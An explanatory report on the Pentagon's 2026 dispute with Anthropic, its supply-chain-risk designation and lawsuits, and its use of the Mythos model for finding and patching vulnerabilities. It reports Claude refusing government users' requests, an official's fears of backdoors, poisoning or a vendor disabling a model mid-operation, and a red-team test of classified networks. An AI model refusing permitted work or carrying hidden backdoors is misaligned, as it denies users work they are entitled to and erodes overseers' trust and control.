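# The Pentagon's use of Anthropic's Mythos while phasing the company out

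## How the Pentagon came to rely on a company it then banned

On 12 May 2026 Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), told a conference in Washington that the department was using an artificial intelligence model from Anthropic to find and repair security flaws in software across the US government. He said it was also removing Anthropic's products from its own work, Stone reported for Reuters. The department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk two months earlier. The Trump administration has used the name Department of War for the department since September 2025, as do most of the court papers.

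### Claude, Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic is a San Francisco company whose founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2021. Its main product is Claude, a large language model, which is a program that learns patterns from vast amounts of text and uses them to answer questions, write and analyse. With access to other software, Claude can also act as an agent, working through multi-step tasks without a person directing each step.

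A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to hijack a system, disrupt it or steal data. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Finding vulnerabilities is useful to both defenders and attackers, because whoever finds one first can report it for patching or write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it.

Claude Mythos Preview, or Mythos, is a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and withheld from general release. Its skill at security work came from its strength in coding and reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In a few weeks, by its own count, the company used Mythos to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security,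 that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's access to complete control. The maintainers of all three programs have since patched the flaws Anthropic described.

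Anthropic judged that attackers with such a model could do severe damage, so it gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. The named launch partners included no government body, but Anthropic said it was in continuing talks with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive capabilities. In October 2026 Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger access scheme for vetted security professionals, which also covers a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

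### Into the classified networks

By the time Mythos appeared, the US military had been using Claude for about two years. Defence and intelligence agencies started in 2024, and that November Anthropic made a deal with Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis company that works mainly for government and defence customers. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that Claude would run on a Palantir system rated Impact Level 6, a Pentagon security grade for classified data. The first uses on offer were reviewing documents faster and giving officials better information for decisions.

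From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, versions of Claude that Anthropic built for national security users. Anthropic announced them that June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) and restricted them to people who work in classified environments.

The fullest public record of the relationship is the list of undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court found that Pentagon users worked under looser terms than ordinary customers. By January 2026, those terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involved. Both restrictions were contract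 terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

For more than a year, the Pentagon worked under these restrictions without showing alarm. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, approved Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work. A month later, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million for Anthropic to build prototypes with it and tune them on Pentagon data.

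Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI won contracts with the same ceiling. But as late as 24 February 2026, all three were still working only on unclassified networks, according to the Associated Press report *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* (Klepper, O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). Getting onto classified networks is slow. Michael later said they take so much integration work that he could not simply switch on a few other models when he wanted them.

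Claude's most important use was in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence data, which Palantir runs. Maven puts feeds from drones, satellites and radar onto a single map, marks possible targets, compares the weapons within reach and lets an operator order a strike. It helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. That figure is for the whole platform, of which Claude was one part. Separate computer-vision models pick out objects in the video. Claude was the language model, which lets analysts ask questions in plain English, work through documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

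### The all-lawful-uses clause

The dispute started over a different system in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for offering AI models to its three million military and civilian staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it must first drop every usage restriction and sign an all-lawful-uses clause, which would let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude for anything the law permits.

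The Department of War (2026) turned its negotiating demand into general policy on 9 January 2026, in an AI strategy signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth. He called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also asked for the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon had thus committed itself both to having the newest AI and to rejecting the conditions on which one of the leading suppliers sold it.

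Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Michael from early December until 4 March. Amodei thought surveillance law was out of date. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can automatically combine them into a picture of anyone's life, for the whole population. If that is legal, a promise to stay within the law does not rule it out. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) conceded that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but held that today's models are too unreliable to run them. He wrote that he had offered joint research to improve them and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

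Pentagon officials objected mainly to a supplier setting any limits. They said they would use Claude lawfully and would not accept a company's rules on top of the law. So although the two sides largely agreed that the worries were reasonable, they could still end up without a contract.

The Pentagon's view hardened in January, after Anthropic asked Palantir whether its AI had been used in the US raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the question routine. The Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), a *Fortune* report on a podcast interview with Michael. Michael said he told Hegseth he worried that if the software failed or a guardrail caused a refusal during the next such fight, troops would be at risk and there was no second supplier. This was the "whoa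 moment" for the department's leadership. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that, before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question. The court did not name the operation but appears to have been describing the same exchange.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. A person familiar with the meeting told Klepper and colleagues that the tone was cordial. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the all-lawful-uses clause.

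Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk. This is a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems, and it lets the Pentagon exclude them. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that his company could not "in good conscience" agree. He called the threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as indispensable. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wished.

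### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. that Friday, before the deadline, President Donald Trump announced on Truth Social, his social media platform, that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time.

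A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order on X. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and went much further than the president had, barring the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. In the same post, he said Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

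That grace period reflects how heavily the Pentagon depended on Claude. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service the same day, and the Treasury announced the following Monday that it was ending all use. But on 7 March, as Ma reported, the military was still using Anthropic's technology in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify potential targets. Michael had turned to OpenAI, which announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. He also brought xAI onto the classified side and was working to add Google, all on the same terms, because he wanted redundancy.

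### The designation and the lawsuits

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter a day later. The designation rests on two statutes. The Section 3252 designation comes under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law that protects national security systems, and the FASCSA designation comes under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, at 41 U.S.C. § 4713.

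The formal label was narrower than Hegseth's post. Contractors had to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work but could keep using it for everything else, as Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He also promised to supply the Pentagon at nominal cost, with support from engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed. On the day he wrote, 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, or until about the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products.

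The two sides were still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, a day after the designation, when Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and said, "I think we are very close here". They did not reach an agreement, and the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It challenged the Section 3252 designation in the Northern District of California. It brought the FASCSA case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because the 2018 act allows an excluded company to seek review there within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In both cases, Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its speech, had given it no proper hearing and had exceeded its statutory powers.

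The two courts soon disagreed. On 26 March the California court temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the Section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April, a day after Anthropic announced Mythos, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The text of its order appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). As a result, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Anthropic could not hold Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. This was still the case on 12 May. The final rulings, in August and September, split the same way, according to The National Law Review. By November Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic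 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Timeline to 12 May 2026

- **2024:** US defence and intelligence agencies begin using Claude. The deal with Palantir and Amazon follows in November.
- **March 2025:** The Pentagon starts using Claude Gov.
- **July 2025:** Anthropic wins a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.
- **Autumn 2025:** The Pentagon demands an all-lawful-uses clause.
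- **9 January 2026:** Hegseth extends the demand to all AI contracts.
- **24 February:** Hegseth gives Amodei until Friday to accept.
- **27 February:** Trump and Hegseth announce the ban, with six months for the Pentagon's phase-out.
- **3 March:** Hegseth signs the supply-chain-risk designation.
- **9 March:** Anthropic sues in California and in Washington.
- **26 March:** The California court blocks the orders and the Section 3252 designation.
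- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Mythos and Project Glasswing.
- **8 April:** The D.C. Circuit leaves the FASCSA designation in force.
- **17 April:** Amodei discusses Mythos with senior White House officials.
- **12 May:** Michael says the Pentagon is deploying Mythos while the phase-out continues.

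## What the Pentagon was doing with Mythos, and under what authority

Most of what the public knows about the deployment comes from two short news reports of Michael's appearance at the Politico Security Summit on 12 May. Stone reported that the Pentagon was deploying Mythos as part of Project Glasswing and that Michael still planned to remove Anthropic's products from the department's work in the coming months. Michael called the model's arrival "a national security moment". He said the flaws it finds have always existed, but AI tools now let defenders find and patch them faster and let attackers exploit them faster. He thought Anthropic's lead was temporary and expected similar models soon from OpenAI, xAI and Google.

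MeriTalk quoted Michael at greater length. He said the government would use Mythos "to find and patch your vulnerabilities" and would do the same with models from OpenAI, which had announced a rival, GPT-5.5-Cyber, the week before. But he also described the work as "using them to figure out what they can do" and as a way to decide how the government should respond. The word "deploying" is Stone's, and neither report quotes Michael using it.

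Stone did not name the offices running Mythos or the systems they were checking. He did not say how many flaws had been found or mention a contract or price. "Across the U.S. government" could mean that Pentagon staff were checking other agencies' software, or that each agency was checking its own. Michael told the summit that "the government, writ large, not just the Department of War" had to look at what Mythos could do, which suggests the latter.

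### What later reporting filled in

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect classified networks, is the only Pentagon office that reporters have identified as using Mythos. Two sources had told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) by 19 April that the NSA was using the model, and one of them said the department was using it more widely. Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with it. Officials gave more detail in August in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), which first ran in the New York Times. They said the Pentagon did not allow Claude for intelligence analysis or for writing code, but the NSA could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. Part of that work was testing the defences of the US military's own networks.

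Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems, including classified ones, under Project Glasswing, according to an Associated Press story that Reuters relayed in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* (2026). Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that this was a red-team test, in which friendly testers play the attacker, and not an outside breach. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, attributing this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's command for operations in computer networks. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours,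 but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment, according to SecurityWeek. The official's version is safer to rely on, since Warner was repeating in a sentence what someone else had told him. None of these accounts gives the number of flaws found or patched.

The best evidence on price is a finding by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic had put considerable effort into making important software safer and had not charged its national security customers for the work. The court did not say which customers it meant, but the Pentagon may well have paid nothing. The Pentagon may not have signed a new contract either, since it had cancelled its existing ones in March and Michael said on 12 May that Anthropic was "not going to be a vendor". One of Axios' sources said the NSA was among the organisations with access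 to Mythos that Anthropic had not named. If so, the agency probably got Mythos as a participant in a restricted programme rather than buying it in the ordinary way.

### From evaluating to deploying

Eleven days before the summit, Michael had used more cautious language. *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'* (Jain, 2026) reports that in a CNBC interview on 1 May he described the NSA and the Commerce Department as evaluating models. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* has him speaking in similar terms of broad interest across the government in assessing Mythos, which he called "independent" of the effort to move off Claude. On 7 May, he ruled out any reconciliation with the company and called Mythos a broader "cyber moment" (Nazzaro, *Pentagon CTO rules out resolution with Anthropic*). Stone's "deploying" followed on 12 May.

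"Evaluate" and "deploy" describe different commitments. An organisation evaluates a model by running it on a sample of work for a limited time to judge what it can do. Once the organisation deploys the model, staff act on its results as part of their normal work and may come to depend on it. The phase-out was meant to end that dependence, so evaluating Mythos would conflict with the Pentagon's policy much less than deploying it would.

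In security work, testing a model is hard to separate from using it. The only sure way to learn whether a model can find flaws in a particular network is to try it on that network, and if it finds a real flaw, someone has to fix it, even if the exercise is called a test. The Pentagon formally separated the two, at least for Claude. The California court found that the department and outside cloud providers tested each new Claude model before the department approved it for operational use. Neither Stone nor MeriTalk reported whether Mythos had gone through that process.

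The change between 1 May and 12 May may therefore owe more to a reporter's choice of verb than to a new decision. Michael used the phrase "national security moment" on both dates. On 12 May, Michael himself described both patching flaws and finding out what the models could do, and officials were still calling the NSA's use experimental in August. But senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and people do not usually say that about a model they are only assessing. The NSA was most likely checking real networks and using the results, under a permission that the Pentagon could describe as temporary.

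The Pentagon's interest in Mythos went beyond defence. The NSA was also using the model to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and Rudd had set up a task force on using leading AI models across the Pentagon's missions. Politico linked the task force to offensive operations, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Plans to Adopt and Weaponize Latest Cyber-Capable AI Models*. Anthropic has told Politico that it is open to such use of Mythos.

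### How a model finds and fixes a flaw

The defensive work starts with a copy of a program's code. The model reads it for places where the program relies on a condition that an outsider could break. For example, a program might work safely only if incoming messages fit in the space reserved for them. When the model finds such a place, it reports a suspected flaw, with its location and an explanation. Reading code can turn up problems that automated testing misses, like the old flaw in FFmpeg.

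Many suspicions turn out to be wrong, often because another part of the program already prevents the problem. The next step is to run the program on a machine isolated from working systems and check that the fault occurs. A model that can build and run software can do much of this itself. This saves people a great deal of time, because a team that receives thousands of unconfirmed suspicions has to sort them by hand and may overlook the serious ones.

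Staff then rank the confirmed flaws by how easily an attacker could reach each one, what the attacker could do with it and how many machines run the program. They also need to know what those machines are for, because the same flaw matters more in a system that tracks missiles than in one that books meeting rooms. A model may not be able to determine a machine's purpose from the code alone.

The model drafts patches for the flaws at the top of the list. Engineers repeat the check that confirmed each flaw to see that it is gone, and run the program's other tests to make sure the patch hasn't broken anything. Someone who knows the software should also review each patch, since it can hide a symptom without fixing the cause. Finally, administrators install the new version on every machine that runs the program, since each machine remains exposed until it is updated.

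Some Pentagon officials hoped that AI would speed up the whole sequence. Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, said that organisations now take days or weeks to patch a flaw, and that models like Mythos could find and fix one in "minutes to seconds", according to GovConWire's *Pentagon Leader Sees ‘Opportunity’ in Anthropic’s Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos* (2026). She was describing what might become possible, and her claim is most plausible for software still in development, where a programmer can correct a mistake before anyone installs it. Sutton named secure new code as one of the main benefits.

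Software already in use is harder to fix. The government does not own much of the code it runs, so it has to report a flaw to the company or volunteers who maintain the program and wait for a patch. Administrators may then need to shut a system down to install it, and a commander may not be able to spare the system that week. Some systems are so old that nobody still maintains them. The security advisory firm IANS describes older and custom-built systems as especially hard to modernise in *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026). It recommends isolating such systems and watching them more closely while their owners plan an upgrade. These measures limit what an attacker can do with a flaw but do not remove it.

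A faster search can make this backlog worse. If it confirms ten times as many flaws, the same number of engineers must review, test and install ten times as many patches. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts pressure on everyone who has not yet installed it. Drew Bagley of CrowdStrike, a security company in Project Glasswing, argued in a podcast summarised by Threat Beat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026) that attackers will be able to find and combine flaws faster than traditional patching cycles can handle. He added that some operators of critical infrastructure will face risks they cannot remove by patching. CrowdStrike sells the kind of continuous monitoring he recommends, but his point does not depend on its products. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) goes further, arguing that armed forces will have to learn to keep operating with intruders already inside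 their networks.

The number of flaws Mythos found, if the Pentagon ever publishes it, will therefore not show how much safer the networks became. That depends on how many patches administrators installed on working machines. The work also has no natural end, because programmers keep changing their code and adding new mistakes, but the Pentagon had given itself until September to stop using Anthropic's products.

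### The removal order and its exemptions

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave the order in the memo of early March. The court dates the memo 5 March, but the copies that reporters saw are dated 6 March. Davies gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks", and from the lists and marketplaces they use to buy technology. The ban covered all current and future defence contracts. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reported that contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify by the end of the 180 days that they had complied. Davies wanted the products removed first from systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military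 commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that the key systems affected also included those for cyber warfare. The Pentagon therefore took up Mythos in one of the fields from which Davies had ordered Anthropic's products removed.

She did allow exemptions, which let a use continue after the deadline, in "rare and extraordinary circumstances" for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". A component that wanted one had to submit a comprehensive plan to reduce the risk, and only Davies could approve it. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests", because most suppliers would find it very hard to certify that they had removed every trace of Anthropic.

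Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) revealed in July that Davies had issued a second memo on 2 April, which gave components 180 days from that date. This moved the deadline from 1 September to 29 September, which the department's website for reporting compliance confirms. The original 180 days had run from 5 March, so 12 May was day 68 on the old count and day 40 on the new one.

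The April memo is almost identical to the March one, except that Davies no longer described Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Breaking Defense had no explanation from the Pentagon, but the timing suggests that Davies was responding to a California court ruling from a week earlier. The ruling blocked the Section 3252 designation but did not prevent the Pentagon from lawfully changing suppliers. Without the label, Davies could present the removal as a lawful change of supplier.

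The order was slow to reach the people who had to carry it out. The Air Force issued its own version only on 21 May, nine days after Michael's statement. On 9 July, the Air Force's research laboratory told contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and to remove them by 1 September. Complying was difficult because a contractor may not know that a program it bought from another company relies on Claude.

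### Whether a new deployment fitted the removal period

Hegseth had allowed six more months of Anthropic's services "to allow for a seamless transition" to another supplier. A phase-out gives people time to stop using what they already have, and adopting another Anthropic product does nothing to help with that. Anthropic announced Mythos a month after the March memo and five days after the April one. Although the company had briefed officials beforehand, no part of the Pentagon had ever relied on the model, so none needed time to stop using it.

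According to published accounts, Davies' order set a date by which Anthropic's products had to be gone but did not expressly forbid a component to start using one before then. Read literally, it allowed an office to run Mythos in May as long as it stopped by 29 September. That would suit a short evaluation much better than a continuing programme of patching. But Davies' instructions about buying lists and future contracts make it unlikely that she meant to allow new products.

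An exemption would have settled the question of authority, but the reports of the deployment by Stone, MeriTalk and the New York Times do not mention one. The Times reported that the NSA "was still allowed to use its products" despite the ban, without saying who had allowed it or on what terms. Michael could not have granted an exemption, because Davies had reserved that power. A request would have had a reasonable chance in April, because defending military networks is plausibly mission-critical and the NSA could argue that no other model was comparable. By 12 May that argument was weaker, since OpenAI had announced a competitor and Michael was saying that others would follow.

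A civilian agency needed no exemption to run Mythos on its own systems in May. Davies' memo covered only the Pentagon and its contractors, and on 26 March the California court had blocked Trump's order to the rest of the government.

The FASCSA designation was still in force against the Pentagon, but it may not have covered this kind of use. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Pentagon notified Anthropic that the risk came from using the company's products in "covered procurements", meaning certain purchases. If Anthropic provided Mythos free and without a contract, the Pentagon could argue that it had not purchased anything. Michael came close to this argument when he said that Anthropic would not be a vendor, but he did not state a legal basis. An obvious weakness of the argument is that the supposed danger of a supplier's software does not depend on whether the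 customer paid for it.

The clearest obstacle to using Mythos was therefore the Pentagon's own policy, which Davies could waive and Hegseth could change. The department did not apply it rigidly elsewhere. The Air Force had ordered contractors to purge Anthropic's products by 1 September, but in August it told them to "stand by" because, for the moment, they did not have to. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that the pause was temporary and that the order to remove Anthropic was absolute. Michael said that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). After the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation, a spokesperson said that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*), but did not say whether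 that included the NSA's work with Mythos.

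## The Pentagon's case for using Mythos while removing Anthropic

Michael saw no conflict between removing Anthropic and using Mythos. He does not appear to have set out the whole argument in one place, so this account combines his remarks with those of his allies. In their view, the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves a say over lawful operations, so the Pentagon had to remove Anthropic from the systems that commanders use to fight. But models that find software flaws quickly threaten government networks no matter who makes them, so the government had to repair those networks at once with the best tool it could get. Using Mythos temporarily for these repairs gave Anthropic no influence over operations, so the Pentagon was not conceding that the company was safe to rely on.

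### A say over lawful operations

In February Michael said that a company could not sell AI to the military and then stop it from doing "Department of War things" (Lazarus, 2026, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*). He also accused Amodei of having a "God complex". His underlying point was about accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws that bind the military, but neither chose Amodei, so on this view it doesn't matter whether his two usage restrictions are wise. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. If so, the restrictions would have had little practical effect on the Pentagon.

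Amodei answered that a developer knows how its product fails. In an email to Michael on 15 January, he wrote that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave" and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. This argument works well for autonomous weapons, where he objected that Claude is too unreliable, but less well for surveillance, where he mainly objected that the law is out of date. The surveillance objection is a judgement about policy, the kind Michael did not want a supplier to make for him.

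Michael also worried about limits inside the model. In March he told CNBC that the Pentagon couldn't have a company with "a different policy preference that is baked into the model" polluting its supply chain and leaving troops with ineffective weapons and body armour, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. He was referring partly to Claude's constitution, which sets out principles that Anthropic trains the model to follow, including respect for privacy and political freedom. Tendencies that come from training are harder to see than the terms of a contract, which a customer can read and negotiate, and a commander might first learn of one when the model refuses a task.

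A majority of the D.C. Circuit accepted this concern in September, noting that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The refusals that government lawyers cited in California occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov.

### The memorandum of 2 March

Michael made his formal case in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban and a day before Hegseth signed the designation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the memo contains the government's entire rationale, and the Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before that date. Michael wrote that the danger began when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and that it grew during the negotiations until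 it was, in his view, "an unacceptable national security threat".

On the technical side, Michael worried that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", a system whose inner workings it could not inspect. He thought Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors (concealed ways into a system), and that Anthropic might try to disable the model or change its behaviour during a battle. He also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Days later, on the All-In podcast, he raised the possibility that a rogue developer could "poison the model", for example by training it to give false answers on purpose, Ma reported.

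Anthropic replied that it cannot reach a model after delivering it, and that a delivered model does not change. The government offered no evidence against this in California and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery, and said this risk existed whatever the contract allowed. That makes the Pentagon's position harder to defend, because if signing the all-lawful-uses clause would not have removed the risk, Anthropic's refusal to sign did not create it. Michael could still answer that the refusal showed the company would put its own judgement ahead of its customer's. But the case would then rest on whether Anthropic can be trusted, rather than on any particular weakness in Claude.

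Michael also wrote that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain", which suggests that commanders would need the company's permission to act. He explained the phrase in a court declaration on 24 March, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two usage restrictions. The California court treated this as an offer to relax the restrictions and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations.

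The two descriptions are compatible. Allowing exceptions by telephone gave the Pentagon more freedom than a flat prohibition, but an officer who wanted a Claude-based weapon to fire on its own during an attack would still have had to call Anthropic first. Michael had reason to find that unworkable. His phrase was misleading about how often this would happen, because the calls would have concerned only two uses, and Parnell had said the Pentagon wanted neither.

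The complaint about the press is the weakest part of the memorandum. Michael accused Anthropic of exploiting the talks for public relations and of acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Amodei had published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. But the Pentagon also argued its case in public. Hegseth had said that it would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and news reports in those weeks gave both sides' positions. The court found that the private negotiations stayed respectful throughout.

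A customer may reasonably take a supplier's public criticism as a sign that the business relationship is failing, but it is poor evidence that the supplier would sabotage its product. The government's lawyers said that the Pentagon would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without any public statement. The California court did not believe them, but if they were right, Michael's case did not depend on the complaint about public criticism.

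Semafor reported another source of anger, an internal memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and Trump. The memo leaked on 4 March, and people familiar with the matter said it spurred officials to follow through on the designation. But Hegseth had signed the designation a day earlier, and the court saw nothing to suggest that the Pentagon knew of the memo by then.

### The question about a military operation

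Michael's last complaint in the memorandum was that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations, although the existing contract clearly permitted that use. He appears to mean the exchange with Palantir after the Maduro raid, which had led to the "whoa moment" at the Pentagon. In a declaration on 17 March, he said an unnamed Anthropic executive had made the comment to a company that supplies operational software.

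The California court could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, had a moral or legal concern, or meant something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. No one disputed Amodei's assurance that Anthropic had no objection. He also wrote publicly on 26 February that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

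The California court described only a question followed by an assurance, but Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, described a more serious episode. He wrote that a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in "an ongoing overseas military operation" left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. The timing is also unclear, because Katsas called the operation ongoing, while Michael said on a podcast that Anthropic asked after the raid, when a refusal could no longer have affected it.

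The difference matters because this is the only incident in the memorandum that involved a real operation. Michael had good reason to fear that Anthropic would interfere with the next operation if it had argued that its contract prohibited the use, but his fear was mostly speculation if an executive had merely asked a business partner how the software was used. Amodei's assurance would not have satisfied Michael either way, because it covered one use and he was worried about future operations.

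### The America First Policy Institute

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, makes a version of the case that depends less on any one incident. Its chief legal affairs officer argued in April that once a company is closely involved in national security operations, the government may treat uncertainty, conditions and claims to a private veto as supply-chain concerns (O’Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). In her view, operational control "can't rest with a private permission structure".

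After the California ruling in August, Thayer (2026) conceded in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he argued that it can't expect the benefits of being built into military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He wrote that a supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it never intends sabotage.

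Everyone agrees that Anthropic put conditions on Claude, so AFPI can make this argument without showing that the company is hostile or has a backdoor. The argument also explains why the Pentagon might reject terms it had accepted for more than a year, since a restriction that causes no trouble in a trial becomes more worrying once a targeting system depends on the product.

"Veto" overstates Anthropic's power. Its restrictions were only contract terms, and it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. It could complain, go to court or decline to supply the next model. Those steps could disrupt the Pentagon's plans over months, which is a fair reason to look for another supplier, but they would not stop an operation already under way.

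AFPI filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, while 15 supported Anthropic. Neither O'Neill nor Thayer discussed Mythos in these statements, which support removing Anthropic but don't address the exception.

### Relying on one supplier

Michael also told CNBC on 1 May that it was irresponsible for the Pentagon to have depended on a single AI company, Jain reported. On 7 May the journalist David Sanger asked him whether the Pentagon and Anthropic could settle their dispute and sign a deal for classified networks. "Never again will we be single-threaded with any one model," Michael replied, in remarks from The Hill that Threat Beat relayed. "Single-threaded" is a programming term for software that does one task at a time, so one stuck task holds up all the others.

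By September he was calling the reliance on one model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He told reporters that the chosen model might have fallen behind its competitors and left troops with a worse tool (Vincent).

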